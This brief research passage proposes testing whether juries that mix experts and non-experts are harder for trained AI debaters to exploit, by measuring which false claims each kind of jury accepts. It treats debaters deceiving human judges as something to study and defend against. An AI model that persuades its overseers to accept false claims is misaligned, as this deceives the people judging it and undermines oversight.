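A jury that mixes experts and non-experts might be harder to exploit. To test this, researchers could train debaters against expert, non-expert and mixed juries, then measure which false claims each jury accepts.
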